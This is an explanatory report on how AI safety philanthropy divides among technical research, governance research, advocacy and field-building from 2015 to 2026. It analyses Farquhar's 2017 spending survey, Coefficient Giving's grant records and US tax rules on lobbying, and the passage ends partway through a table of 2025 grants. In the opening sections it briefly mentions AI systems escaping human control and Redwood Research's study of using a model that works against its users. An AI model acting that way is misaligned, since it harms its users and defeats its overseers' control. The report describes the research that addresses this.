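# How AI Safety Philanthropy Divides Between Research, Policy and Public Advocacy, 2015 to 2026

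## What is being divided, and how a grant is counted

AI safety philanthropy is money that private donors give to reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, such as systems that escape human control or help someone build a biological weapon. It pays for policy institutes, lobbyists, videos, street protests and research on AI systems. In AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), Sebastian Farquhar estimated total spending in 2015 at about $3.3m, including safety researchers at companies. For 2025, the AI fund of one donor, Coefficient Giving, listed $324m in grants, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

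Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest funder in the field. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant rounds with money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and, since 2026, from Moskovitz. Longview Philanthropy mainly advises wealthy donors and recommends grants to them. The field also has smaller pooled funds and platforms, such as Manifund, and a large newcomer, the OpenAI Foundation, which is the nonprofit that owns a large stake in the company OpenAI. The foundation said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130m in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but it had not published a list of them by 1 November.

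No official body records how all AI safety philanthropy divides among its uses, so anyone measuring the split has to invent categories, assign each grant to one, and decide how to count those that fit badly.

### The uses of the money

Technical research is work on making AI systems themselves safe. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend), interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) and evaluations (testing what a model can and will do). One example is Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use a model safely even if the model is working against its users. Governance research studies laws, institutions and company rules for AI, and produces papers, reports or advice. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University, does this kind of work.

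Advocacy consists of lobbying, public communication and grassroots activism. Lobbying means direct attempts to persuade lawmakers or officials to adopt or reject a specific measure. The AI Policy Network, for example, lobbies the US Congress for legal guardrails on AI. Public communication covers media, video, advertising and books that aim to change what the public thinks about AI risk. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that also makes grants, runs the Digital Media Accelerator, which funds people who make online content about AI safety. Grassroots activism means organising ordinary people to protest, petition or contact their representatives, as PauseAI does in its campaign to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems.

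Field-building is a separate category from these five uses because it can serve any of them. It consists of courses, fellowships, events and offices that bring people into the field. For example, someone who finishes a course at BlueDot Impact, which started in 2022 as a training organisation, may go on to a laboratory, a ministry or a campaign group, and the grant that paid for the course looks the same in all three cases.

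The boundaries between the categories are unclear, especially between governance research and lobbying. A think tank report which concludes that Congress should license large AI training runs can count as research under US tax rules, though many readers would see it as an attempt to change the law. According to Alliance for Justice's guide for charities, *What is Lobbying Under the 501h Election* (2021), a report can reach a specific conclusion and still qualify if it sets out the facts fully and fairly, with enough information for readers to reach their own view, and the organisation makes it available to the public, a part of the public or government bodies.

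Tax law also differs from ordinary speech in how it classifies appeals to the public. Under US federal regulations (eCFR), "grass roots lobbying" means trying to influence legislation by swaying public opinion, and the message must refer to specific legislation. A march for a worldwide halt to AI development that names no bill is therefore grassroots activism but not lobbying in the legal sense. A television campaign about a ballot measure is public communication in ordinary speech, but Alliance for Justice classes it as direct lobbying because voters act as the legislature.

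### Why grant lists contain so little lobbying

The legal form of a US nonprofit determines who can fund it. A 501(c)(3), named after a paragraph of the tax code, is a charity in the usual sense. Its donors can deduct their gifts, but it may lobby only within limits and may not campaign for or against candidates. The IRS, the US tax agency, confirms that a 501(c)(4), or social welfare organisation, may make lobbying its sole activity. Its donors get no charitable deduction. Political action committees, which exist to influence elections, belong to a class the tax code calls 527 organisations. Gifts to these are not deductible either, according to the IRS's comparison chart.

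Private foundations, the usual vehicle for a rich family's giving, face a further barrier. According to the IRS's *Private foundation taxable expenditures*, a foundation owes tax on money it spends to influence legislation or the outcome of a specific election. The IRS says a foundation also owes tax on a grant to an organisation that is not a public charity, unless it exercises "expenditure responsibility", which means vetting the recipient and tracking the money until the recipient has accounted for it. The chart in the University of Texas at Austin's *Tax-Exempt Organizations and Permissible Political Activities* lists access to foundation grants as "open" for 501(c)(3) charities, "restricted" for 501(c)(4) bodies and "forbidden" for 527 organisations.

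So a foundation's grant list will consist almost entirely of charities, whatever its staff think of lobbying, and the absence of political committees is no evidence about the funder's priorities. A donor who cares about elections can give personally, and that gift will appear in election records, if anywhere, rather than among the foundation's grants.

Some lobbying does get into the lists, recorded as general support. The IRS's *General support grants to public charities* gives the example of a charity that takes an unrestricted grant and tells the foundation that it spends a small part of its effort trying to change state mental health law. The foundation owes no tax, even if the charity later uses the grant for lobbying, because the foundation did not earmark it for lobbying. A think tank that works on AI can use an unrestricted grant the same way, and the public list will not show that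 the money went to lobbying.

Tax law limits how much lobbying can be hidden there. Charities may choose to have their lobbying judged by a spending formula, which the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* sets out. A charity with a budget of up to $500,000 may spend 20% of it on lobbying. The permitted share falls as the budget grows, and the allowance is capped at $1m. A charity that spends $10m a year may spend $225,000 plus 5% of the $8.5m above $1.5m on lobbying, which comes to $650,000, or 6.5% of its budget. Charities that do not choose the formula face a vaguer rule, that lobbying be no substantial part of what they do. Hidden lobbying by US charities, as the law defines lobbying, can therefore move an estimate by some percentage points but cannot turn a research budget into a lobbying budget. No ceiling applies to reports that argue for a bill while meeting the research exception.

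### What an estimator has to decide

Farquhar counted as AI safety only organisations that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence, meaning the risk that AI far more capable than people causes human extinction or something comparably bad. If an organisation focused only partly on this, he counted a share of its budget based on its mix of projects. He excluded two large groups, people working on near-term AI policy and mainstream computer scientists working on verification and control. Including the policy people would raise the governance share, while including the computer scientists would raise the technical share, so it is hard to know which way his definition skews the split.

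Current figures have the same problem. Manifund puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 total at $409m by adding $85m from a second fund, for global catastrophic risks in general, to the $324m from the AI fund. It also lists $100m as the expected 2026 AI safety giving of Macroscopic, a Swiss foundation, but Macroscopic says it will give up to $100m across all its focus areas, including animal welfare.

Farquhar also counted company spending, which is not philanthropy. He estimated from conversations how much time company researchers spent on safety, and assumed each researcher cost $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing. He acknowledged that a lightly funded researcher who leaves a nonprofit for OpenAI costs roughly ten times as much in this model, though the work may not change. Nearly all company money goes to technical work, so including it inflates the technical share, partly because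 companies pay higher salaries.

Government money can distort the total for field-building. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a compilation of 323 events in the field up to June 2026, finds that field-building received the most money, $326m of the $764m in itemised grants (those listed with a recipient, an amount and a date). But the $326m includes large state programmes, such as the UK taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, which mostly tests models. The figure therefore greatly overstates spending on courses and fellowships. The compilation counts $268m of venture capital in safety start-ups separately because investors expect a return.

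Some money is hard to classify. The UK institute's Alignment Project pools more than £27m from companies, foundations and others, and no one has published who gave what. Nvidia has promised safety researchers computing time rather than cash, and values it at $250m over five years. Coefficient Giving said in October 2026 that it invests in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies and by default donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. If it bought shares in an AI safety company this way, the money would count as AI safety funding by its purpose and global health funding by the shares' final owner.

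Yearly totals also depend on whether a grant is counted when the funder commits the money or when the recipient spends it. Open Philanthropy's $55m grant to found CSET in 2019 covered five years, so an estimator may record $55m in 2019 or $11m a year for five years. Farquhar preferred to count money when the work took place. For a batch of research grants that FLI awarded in 2015, he assumed that the recipients spent nothing that year, 37% of the money in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later, because universities take months to pass grants on.

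Pledges can also go unpaid. *A genealogy of AI safety* lists a pledge of about $160m from the FTX Future Fund, the giving arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and payments of $18.7m to named AI safety recipients before the exchange collapsed in November 2022. The gap is partly because the fund also gave to pandemic prevention and other causes, and partly because some of the pledged money was never paid.

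Even when a donor publishes its grants, its total can depend on how they are counted. In the same compilation, Open Philanthropy's itemised grants add up to $177m and its yearly totals to about $304m. Both figures describe the same money, so adding them together would double-count it. The public lists also have gaps. Coefficient Giving said in September 2026 that it had committed $351m in 2025 to technical safety, security and field-building, which is more than its public database shows for its whole AI fund that year.

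Estimators have the most freedom in classifying grants. They can sort by the purpose of the grant, the recipient's main business, or how the recipient spends its time, and the answers differ. Open Philanthropy's own list of grants, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, includes $660,000 to MATS Research for "AI Safety Research Expenses". This grant is technical research if sorted by purpose, but field-building if sorted by the recipient's main business, because MATS is a training programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. The list also includes $461,069 for Training for Good, a single sum for operating costs and a fellowship in European technology policy, and a grant to Good Ancestors Policy for "Global Catastrophic Risks Advocacy", which could cover lobbying, briefings or public campaigns, on AI or on other risks.

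Sorting by activity would be the most accurate method, but most organisations do not publish the budgets it needs. Farquhar noted that the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, did a good deal of outreach that his categories missed; the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* was arguably outreach too. Manifund uses AI for most of the tagging by cause in Trace, a database of several thousand grants, and warns that the tags may be inaccurate. According to *Announcing Trace*, the database also fills gaps with rough estimates, which are marked as such.

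The last complication is regranting, where one funder gives money to another body that then makes its own grants. BlueDot Impact received a three-year grant of $25.6m from Coefficient Giving in 2025 and has since made more than a thousand small grants. A database that lists both the original grant and the smaller ones counts some dollars twice. CSET may be another case. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI names both Coefficient Giving and CSET among its supporters, and Coefficient Giving is a major funder of CSET. Farquhar handled the problem by recording each sum under the organization that did the work. For example, he listed a research centre under the Future of Humanity Institute although Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy had paid for it through FLI, but he was not sure that he had caught every duplicate in his count.

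### An invented example

The five grants below are invented. One funder makes them all in the same January, and every recipient except the communications group spends its money within the year.

| Recipient | Use | Committed | Spent in first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment lab | Technical research | $4.0m | $4.0m |
| Think tank | Governance research | $2.0m | $2.0m |
| Fellowship | Field-building | $2.0m | $2.0m |
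| Communications group | Public communication | $1.5m over three years | $0.5m |
| Protest group | Grassroots activism | $0.5m | $0.5m |
| Total | | $10.0m | $9.0m |

At commitment, advocacy is $1.5m + $0.5m = $2m, and $2m ÷ $10m = 20%.

An estimator who counts money when it is spent includes only a third of the communications grant in the first year, $1.5m ÷ 3 = $0.5m. Advocacy is then $0.5m + $0.5m = $1m out of $9m, or 11%. Over the full three years the share returns to 20%, so the choice of method affects the annual shares but not the long-run split. The annual figures can still be misleading, because if the funder made no further grants, advocacy would be 100% of its spending in the second and third years.

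If the estimator looks into the think tank and decides that 30% of its grant pays for lobbying, advocacy at commitment rises by $2m × 0.3 = $0.6m to $2.6m, and the share is 26%. That 30% is a high guess for a US charity. If the think tank's whole budget were $2m and it used the IRS formula, it could spend at most $225,000 + 5% of $500,000 = $250,000 on lobbying. That is 12.5% of its budget and would put the advocacy share at 22.5%. Unless the think tank is not a 501(c)(3), the estimator can only reach 30% by counting work that the tax definition leaves out, such as pressing a regulator over a rule or publishing reports that argue for a bill.

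The remaining choices also change the share. Leaving field-building out of the total gives $2m ÷ $8m = 25%. Adding a $10m government programme for technical research gives $2m ÷ $20m = 10%. If the fellowship passes $0.5m on to the alignment lab and a database lists that payment as a new grant, the total becomes $10.5m and the share 19%. Counting first-year spending and treating 30% of the think tank's grant as lobbying combines two choices and gives $1.6m ÷ $9m, or 18%.

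## The 2017 estimate of spending from 2014 to 2017

Farquhar published his survey in February 2017 on the blog of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), and AI Impacts reposted it later that month. The survey appears to be the first attempt to divide AI safety spending by type of work. He estimated total spending at $1.75m for 2014, $3.28m for 2015 and $6.56m for 2016, and forecast $10.5m for 2017. FLI funded the research, and FLI grants make up at least a quarter of the 2016 total.

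### The field he was counting

In 2014 two institutes did almost all the work. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Bostrom's centre at Oxford, spent $0.80m, mostly on broad questions about humanity's long-run future and what could end it, which Farquhar calls macrostrategy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, spent $0.95m on mathematical theory about how an ideal AI agent would reason. MIRI's research agenda put little emphasis on deep learning, the technique behind today's leading AI systems.

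According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, the turning point came in January 2015, when FLI held a conference in Puerto Rico that produced an open letter on AI. Musk gave FLI $10m the same year, according to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, a later survey of funders. Total spending rose by $1.53m in 2015. MIRI's budget grew by $0.70m, company researchers added $0.70m, and the Strategic AI Research Centre, a new body attached to FHI, accounted for the remaining $0.13m.

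In 2016 Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus area, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI launched at the University of California, Berkeley. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which *Timeline of AI safety* calls a landmark paper, came out the same year. Researchers at more than a dozen universities started work on FLI grants. Farquhar says more than 50 organisations had AI safety programmes by then, though his figures assign money to 45 programmes at a little over 30 organisations. Most programmes were tiny, and a typical FLI project spent less than $100,000 that year.

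MIRI was still the largest research group at the end of 2016, with seven research fellows and a budget of $1.75m. Google DeepMind was probably second, with the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers. OpenAI and Google Brain had very few. FHI and its new centre were the only large group working on strategy, while a small team at Yale studied the global politics of AI for low salaries or none.

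### Grant dates and categories

Farquhar counts money in the year the work took place, which matters most for FLI's 2015 grants. FLI's grants to individual projects account for roughly $1.75m of his 2016 total. He puts the recipients' spending that year at 37% of the money, so the whole round would have been worth about $1.75m ÷ 0.37 = $4.7m. If he had counted the grants when they were awarded, his totals would be about $8.0m for 2015 and $4.8m for 2016. Spending would then appear to have fallen by 40% in 2016, whereas by his method it doubled.

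The technical share, however, is about 71% in both years under either method, because FLI's grants had much the same mix as the rest of the spending. If FLI had given mostly to policy work that year, the choice of counting date would have changed the split as well as the total.

He categorized FLI's grants from their abstracts and the other projects from their websites. He thought that some might be in the wrong category but that the large sums were probably right. His closest category to governance research is AI strategy, but the match is only rough. FHI and its sister centre made up 80% of that category in 2016, and the rest includes a Cornell project on computational complexity and a Michigan project on AI threats to the financial system. Governance research probably received a smaller share than AI strategy did, but his figures aren't enough to calculate how much smaller.

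### The split

The table of spending by category in CEA's version of the survey appears to have the ethics and outreach rows swapped. It shows outreach rising from $0.17m in 2016 to $1.10m in 2017, although Farquhar remarks on how little focused outreach there was. His budgets for individual outreach projects add up to about $0.18m in 2016 and $0.16m in 2017. His ethics projects reach $1.10m in 2017, because he expected Cambridge and Carnegie Mellon to spend $0.50m each on new work in that area. The table below swaps the two rows back and adds the technical share, with and without company researchers.

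| Spending, $m | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, universities | 0 | 0 | 1.22 | 1.48 |
| Technical, companies | 0 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| Technical, nonprofits | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 2.08 |
| Strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| Ethics | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 1.10 |
| Outreach | 0 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Rationality training | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | to be decided |
| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 | 9.09 |
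| Technical share | 54% | 72% | 71% | 62% |
| Technical share without companies | 54% | 64% | 62% | 51% |

Strategy fell from 46% of spending in 2014 to 28% in 2015 and 23% in 2016. Farquhar writes that strategy budgets grew by about 20% in 2016, but the table shows them rising 61%, from $0.93m to $1.50m. Because total spending doubled that year, growth of 20% would have cut strategy's share to about 17%. The table is more reliable, because its 2016 rows add up and match the individual budgets. The 20% figure is closer to the growth in 2015, which was 16%, and may be left over from an earlier draft.

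Farquhar also writes that non-technical funding had not kept up with the growth of the field. That is true of the whole period, but all of the lag comes from 2015, when technical spending more than doubled and non-technical spending grew by 16%. In 2016 non-technical spending doubled too, from $0.93m to $1.90m, and he forecast that in 2017 it would grow by about 80% and technical spending by 21%.

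Farquhar thought the lag probably arose because the route into non-technical work is harder to specify and improve than the route into technical work. An exchange in the comments under the survey on the Effective Altruism Forum gives this some support. A reader asked whether strategy research had any equivalent of "Concrete Problems", a document that would tell a newcomer what to work on. The reply was that nothing written for that purpose seemed to exist, and that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was the closest thing. Farquhar suggested setting up a master's or PhD course. He did not test his explanation against the obvious alternative, that donors cared more about technical work, so it is a weak basis for explaining the small non-technical shares of today's much larger field.

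Farquhar gave a different reason for the shortage of outreach, writing that organisations were "stepping carefully" to avoid messages that might frame the issues badly. He thought it might be worth filling the gap over the next year or two. On his figures, outreach took 3% of spending in 2016. It consisted of a conference, an academic project at the Hastings Center and Yale, a school programme and about $30,000 of media work by FLI. Only the media work was public communication, and it made up about 0.5% of total spending. His estimate had no category for lobbying or grassroots activism.

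The true figure for public communication was higher, because research organisations did some of it themselves. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) lists outreach including a book by its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, several essays for general readers, and coverage in *Vanity Fair* and *Wired*. Farquhar's forecast puts almost all of MIRI's 2017 budget under technical research. If a tenth of that budget, about $0.2m, paid for outreach, the outreach total for 2017 would more than double. Applying the same correction to FHI would raise the total further, but neither correction would bring outreach close to spending on strategy.

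### Without the company researchers

Excluding company researchers, whom donors did not fund, lowers the 2016 total from $6.56m to $4.96m. Technical research falls from 71% to 62% of the total, strategy rises from 23% to 30%, and outreach rises to about 4%. Early growth also looks slower, with spending rising by 47% in 2015 instead of 87%.

Excluding companies has a larger effect on the 2017 forecast. Technical research would then have taken 51% of spending, about the same share as in 2014, when the field consisted of two institutes. This is partly because the forecast included $1.10m for ethics, based on announcements of centres that had barely started work.

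The company figures are also the least reliable in the survey. DeepMind's figure for 2016 is $1.0m, which would pay for more than three full years of work at Farquhar's estimate of $300,000 per researcher, but he notes that most of its new safety staff arrived right at the end of the year. Counting only money spent as the work was done should have given a lower figure. The $300,000 estimate, however, could be too low. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* assumes $300,000 to $600,000 for each safety employee at four AI companies in 2023. The technical share for 2016 would be 77% at $600,000 per researcher and 67% at $150,000. Since the share without companies is 62%, these guesses about salaries can move it by as much as 15 points.

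Several researchers also left MIRI, FHI and FLI for DeepMind and OpenAI, so part of the growth in technical spending in 2016 came from the higher cost of employing people who were already in the field.

### How the forecast held up

Farquhar called his forecast for 2017 a very loose guess, and his survey gives a headline total of $10.5m but a table that adds up to about $9.1m. Most of the gap comes from the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills and also ran training for the AI safety community. Farquhar had no 2017 budget for the centre and included an assumed $1m for it only in his charts, which leaves about $0.4m of the gap unexplained. The 2015 column omits the centre, although it spent $920,000 that year, so part of the increase from $6.56m to $10.5m comes from adding it to the count. The forecast growth is 60% using the headline total but 39% on a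 consistent basis, and the later funding overview rightly cites his 2017 figure as about $9m.

No one seems to have counted actual spending in 2017 by his method, but one large item can be checked. His table has $2.08m for technical research at nonprofits, all of it at MIRI, and MIRI's review gives its actual spending as just under $2.1m. This close match is less impressive than it seems, because MIRI had already announced that it planned to spend between $2m and $2.2m. It is also no evidence about the riskier entries, which were FHI, whose own budget he expected to go from $0.70m to $1.30m, and the new centres, which he had not interviewed about their hiring plans.

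MIRI's accounts also show that donations can greatly exceed spending in a given year. It raised $5.85m in 2017, more than two and a half times its 2016 income and more than the $5.66m Farquhar forecast for all technical research, companies included. About 42% of the money came in cryptocurrency, whose price had soared. Technical funding would therefore have boomed in 2017 if measured by donations, but it grew slowly when measured by budgets, which would count the rest of the money in later years. In its fundraising appeal that year, MIRI (2017) estimated that its budget would reach $2.8m in 2018 and $3.5m in 2019 if it hired around ten new research staff.

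The largest grant Farquhar's forecast missed was the $30m that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI for general support in March 2017, a month after he published it. The grant was more than three times his forecast for the whole field. *A genealogy of AI safety* reports that the funder's commitments to technical safety rose from $6.56m in 2016 to $43.2m in 2017. (The 2016 figure matches Farquhar's total for the field that year by coincidence.) The comparison is partly unfair to him because recipients may spend these commitments over several years. It is also unclear how much of the OpenAI grant went to safety work, for which Farquhar had forecast $0.45m at the company in 2017.

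He also warned of a possible funding cliff in 2018, when the grants supporting FHI and FLI's researchers were due to run out. The later estimates show no sign of one. *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), by the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, covers the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most useful ways of doing good. The movement supplied most of the field's donors. The post's estimate for AI safety in 2019 was about $40m, according to the funding overview. The post calls all of its figures extremely rough, and the AI safety figure comes from Open Philanthropy's grant records, so a large multi-year award can count as a single year's spending.

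## The grant records of Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving

Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015, when few other donors were interested, and its public database is the longest record of one funder's spending on it. Each entry lists a title, recipient, focus area, amount and date, but not the type of work. Readers therefore have to infer from the title and recipient whether a grant paid for research, lobbying or training.

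Grant titles often don't show what kind of work was funded. SeedAI received $1.6m in early 2025 for "General Support", and the entry gives no further detail. Some grants have a short description, but it can cover several kinds of work. Open Philanthropy gave the Tony Blair Institute $636,000 over two years to publish papers on AI governance, host roundtables and prepare policy briefings. The papers are governance research and the briefings might be lobbying, but the database lists a single sum for all of it.

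The list also lacks some details, including the amount of a grant to the University of Texas at Austin for research on computational complexity and the recipient of a grant for hackathon prizes. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, publishes a parallel list, the *Grants Database*, with much the same fields and a downloadable spreadsheet. Anyone who merges the two lists has to remove the duplicates first.

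### Categories and teams

For most of the period, one heading covered all of the funder's AI work. An early version of Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the category as technical research to reduce accidents, plus strategic and policy work. Open Philanthropy reported that the category had reached more than 320 grants and $450m by the spring of 2025. After the funder changed its name that November, the equivalent heading was the Navigating Transformative AI Fund. Transformative AI is the funder's term for AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*, a copy of one entry from September 2025, shows both the old and new labels, which suggests that the funder carried its old category over without re-sorting the grants.

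Field-building grants have changed headings more often. A $1.76m grant to the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2019 comes under "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)", but a $1.54m grant for the MATS training programme in November 2022 comes under the AI heading. By 2025 Open Philanthropy was putting AI safety field-building under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". Technical work can also fall outside the AI heading. An $885,000 grant to the University of Texas for "AI Safety Research", for example, has the focus area "Global Catastrophic Risks". A total for the AI heading therefore leaves out some field-building and a little technical research, in amounts that vary from year to year.

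The funder's staff teams correspond more closely to the uses of the money. One team handles technical safety. Luke Muehlhauser directs governance and policy grants, and a capacity-building team handles most training programmes, events and groups. In 2025 Claire Zabel started another team to plan for transformative AI arriving within a few years, and in 2026 Caleb Watney joined to lead AI policy work in Washington. In early 2025 the technical and governance teams ran separate calls for proposals. The technical call covered 21 research areas, with about $40m available, and the governance call covered six areas, including law, company policy and international governance.

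Even so, a grant's team does not determine its category. Muehlhauser helped recommend the 2026 renewal for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and also does technical work, building benchmarks. Conversely, a $615,000 grant to the University of Illinois funded cryptographic methods for auditing AI systems securely. This is computer science, but it would fit well under the governance call's "technical AI governance" area.

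In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025), Alexander Berger, the funder's chief executive, and Emily Oehlsen divide the work differently again, into three pillars called visibility, safeguards and capacity. Visibility includes tests of dangerous capabilities, forecasts, journalism and efforts to build public awareness, and so mixes technical research, governance research and public communication. Safeguards includes both methods for training safer models and proposals for laws, such as California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to adopt certain safety practices. Only capacity matches one of the usual categories, field-building. Berger and Oehlsen give no spending figures for the pillars and say that the funder has paid for only some of the examples they list.

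The size of each team also affects the split. Peter Favaloro, who makes technical safety grants, wrote in reply to a critic that a shortage of grantmakers had limited technical funding over the previous year or two. He added that when his team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start. A low technical share in those years may therefore reflect slow hiring, and a high share later may partly reflect successful hiring. Staff time was still the main constraint in September 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

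### Why the early governance grants went mostly to research

In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020), Muehlhauser defines AI governance broadly, as the norms, laws, politics and institutions that affect how AI turns out for society. He says the funder supported four kinds of work. The first was research on how AI might develop and which policy goals would help, such as the work of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The second was research and advocacy for goals the funder already favoured, such as better methods for checking that advanced systems are reliable. The third was field-building through scholarships and career advice, and the fourth was training and advice for governments and companies.

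He puts CSET in the last group, although most outsiders would call it a research institute. He also notes that many grants support several kinds of work by the same recipient. So the funder's own governance list, like an outsider's count, includes grants that only partly serve governance.

His main reason for caution about advocacy is what he calls "sign uncertainty", meaning that the funder could not tell whether some policies would do good or harm. Tighter regulation in the US and Europe might reduce catastrophic risks, or it might shift AI development to countries with lower safety standards. In his example, a $1m grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing, so its expected benefit is 40 units, at $25,000 each. If the grant also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected benefit falls to 40 − 20 = 20 units and the cost of each doubles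 to $50,000, which may be enough for a funder to turn the grant down.

This is better evidence of the funder's priorities than the grant list, because tax law alone would also produce a list with little lobbying. It shows that in 2020 the funder had its own reason for paying researchers before campaigners, but it is evidence only for that period. By 2025, Berger and Oehlsen were describing specific legislative proposals as valuable, though they also wrote that they were skeptical of regulation aimed at smaller harms and that AI safety work should stay bipartisan.

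Muehlhauser's model of success shows how hard it is to separate research from advocacy. In 1991 the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on the security of Soviet nuclear weapons. The task force presented its findings to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar at a meeting arranged by the president of the Carnegie foundation. Later that year the senators introduced a bill, co-drafted with one of its members, to help the former Soviet states secure and dismantle their arsenals. By 2013 the resulting programme had deactivated more than 7,600 warheads. A grants database would probably list the foundations' money as research, though its most important result was a law.

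### Two grants that dominate their years

According to the compilation of events cited earlier, the funder committed $43.2m to technical safety in 2017, of which $30m (69%) was for OpenAI. That total is more than six times the 2016 figure. Without the OpenAI grant, it would be $13.2m, about double the 2016 figure. If the grant were spread evenly over three years, the 2017 total would be $23.2m.

The $55m for CSET in 2019 went to policy, so it shifts the split the other way. If the funder's other AI grants in a year came to $40m, all of it technical, counting the whole CSET grant in that year would give policy $55m of $95m, or 58%. Spreading the grant over five years would give policy $11m of $51m, or 22%. The grant is also larger than the roughly $40m that 80,000 Hours estimated for all AI safety spending in 2019, so that estimate must have spread the grant over its term or left out some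 or all of it.

The two grants total $85m, at most 19% of the $450m or more that the funder gave under its AI heading in its first decade. A single large grant can make a year look technical or like a turn to policy, so the early record is too uneven to show a trend in the split.

### What the 2025 totals leave out

For 2025, Manifund counts 189 grants worth $324.3m in the Navigating Transformative AI Fund and 43 worth $85.0m in the GCR Opportunities Fund, which covers global catastrophic risks in general. Berger (2026) says in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that the funder directed more than $1bn across all causes that year, so these two funds account for at most 41% of the total.

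Coefficient Giving also says it committed $351m that year to technical safety, security and field-building, up from $168m in 2024. Subtracting this from the two funds' combined $409.3m leaves $58.3m, or 14% of the total, but for several reasons this remainder cannot be treated as policy spending.

The funder does not say whether the $351m includes policy. Policy is not among the three areas it names, but the same post presents Epoch's renewal, which the governance director helped to recommend, as an example of the growth it describes. If the $351m includes policy, the remainder cannot be used to estimate policy spending. If it does not, the remainder still combines policy spending with whatever the GCR Opportunities Fund gave to causes other than AI.

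The $351m is also $26.7m more than the AI fund's listed total for the whole year, so some of it must come from another fund or be missing from the database. Any unlisted grants in the $351m increase the true remainder by the same amount. If one unlisted grant of $36.6m were included, the remainder would be $94.9m instead of $58.3m. Manifund acknowledged in an earlier edition of the bulletin that the total for grants outside the public list is unknown.

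Donors other than Good Ventures also make the records harder to interpret. In its call for governance proposals, Open Philanthropy said that strong applications might get money from Good Ventures or from more than 20 other philanthropists it advises on grants, though each of them gave far less to the issue. Across all causes, such donors gave more than $200m through Coefficient Giving in 2025. Moskovitz's own gifts through SFF are separate from these grants.

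MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page recruiting fellows to work with the funder's technical team, gives a better technical figure: the team made more than $150m in grants in 2025. That is at least 43% of the $351m and at least 37% of the two funds' listed total. It leaves up to $201m of the $351m for security, field-building and anything else the figure includes. Spending on technical research could be higher, since other teams may pay for some as well, or lower, if the team also made grants for training.

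### A search for "policy"

In 2026 a post on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that donors should give more to lobbying and less to research. As evidence, it reported that only three of the 158 grants that Coefficient Giving's AI fund then listed for 2025 appeared to be for policy work. The three went to RAND, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and Training for Good.

A commenter replied that there were more, and named five among the grants over $1m alone. The recipients were the Oxford AI Governance Initiative, Global Shield, the Center for a New American Security, GovAI and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. The author conceded that searching for the word "policy" had not been a robust method. (Tarbell is a doubtful example, because journalism is closer to public communication or field-building than to policy.)

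Running the same search on part of the funder's list shows the size of the error. One page of Open Philanthropy's records from early 2025 has 25 grants, 24 of them with amounts, which add up to $27.9m. The word "policy" appears in the title or recipient of just two, Training for Good's fellowship and Good Ancestors Policy, which together received $1.04m, or 4% of the money. The search misses the following grants:

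| Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|
| Oxford AI Governance Initiative | $5,423,018 |
| GovAI, two grants | $3,436,820 |
| Global Shield | $2,320,000 |
| Institute for Security and Technology, on chip export controls | $240,597 |

These add $11.4m and bring the share for policy, governance and related advocacy to 45%. The share for the whole year is far lower, because the page has none of 2025's largest technical grants. Even so, the search would have missed more than nine-tenths of the relevant money.

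The post was also based on an incomplete list. By November 2026 Manifund counted 189 grants for 2025, 31 more than the post included, presumably because the funder adds grants long after it makes them. Downloading the database in the spring will therefore give a different split for the previous year than downloading it in the autumn.

The author's narrower point still holds after the correction. The author was mainly looking for grants to 501(c)(4) organisations, and believed that all five of the commenter's examples were 501(c)(3) charities. The one notable exception the author had found was a $3m grant in 2024 to Americans for Responsible Innovation, though the funder's entry lists the recipient as the Center for Responsible Innovation.

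### Sorting the large 2025 grants by recipient

Classifying recipients one by one works better than a keyword search, though some of the choices are still arbitrary. The table below sorts ten 2025 awards of more than $2m each. The lower count assigns as little as is plausible to governance and advocacy, and the higher count adds the doubtful cases.

| Recipient | $m | Lower count | Higher count |
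|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | 36.6 | Technical | Technical |
| FAR.AI (three years) | 28.7 | Technical | Two-thirds technical, one-third governance research |
| BlueDot Impact (three years) | 25.6 | Field-building | Field-building |
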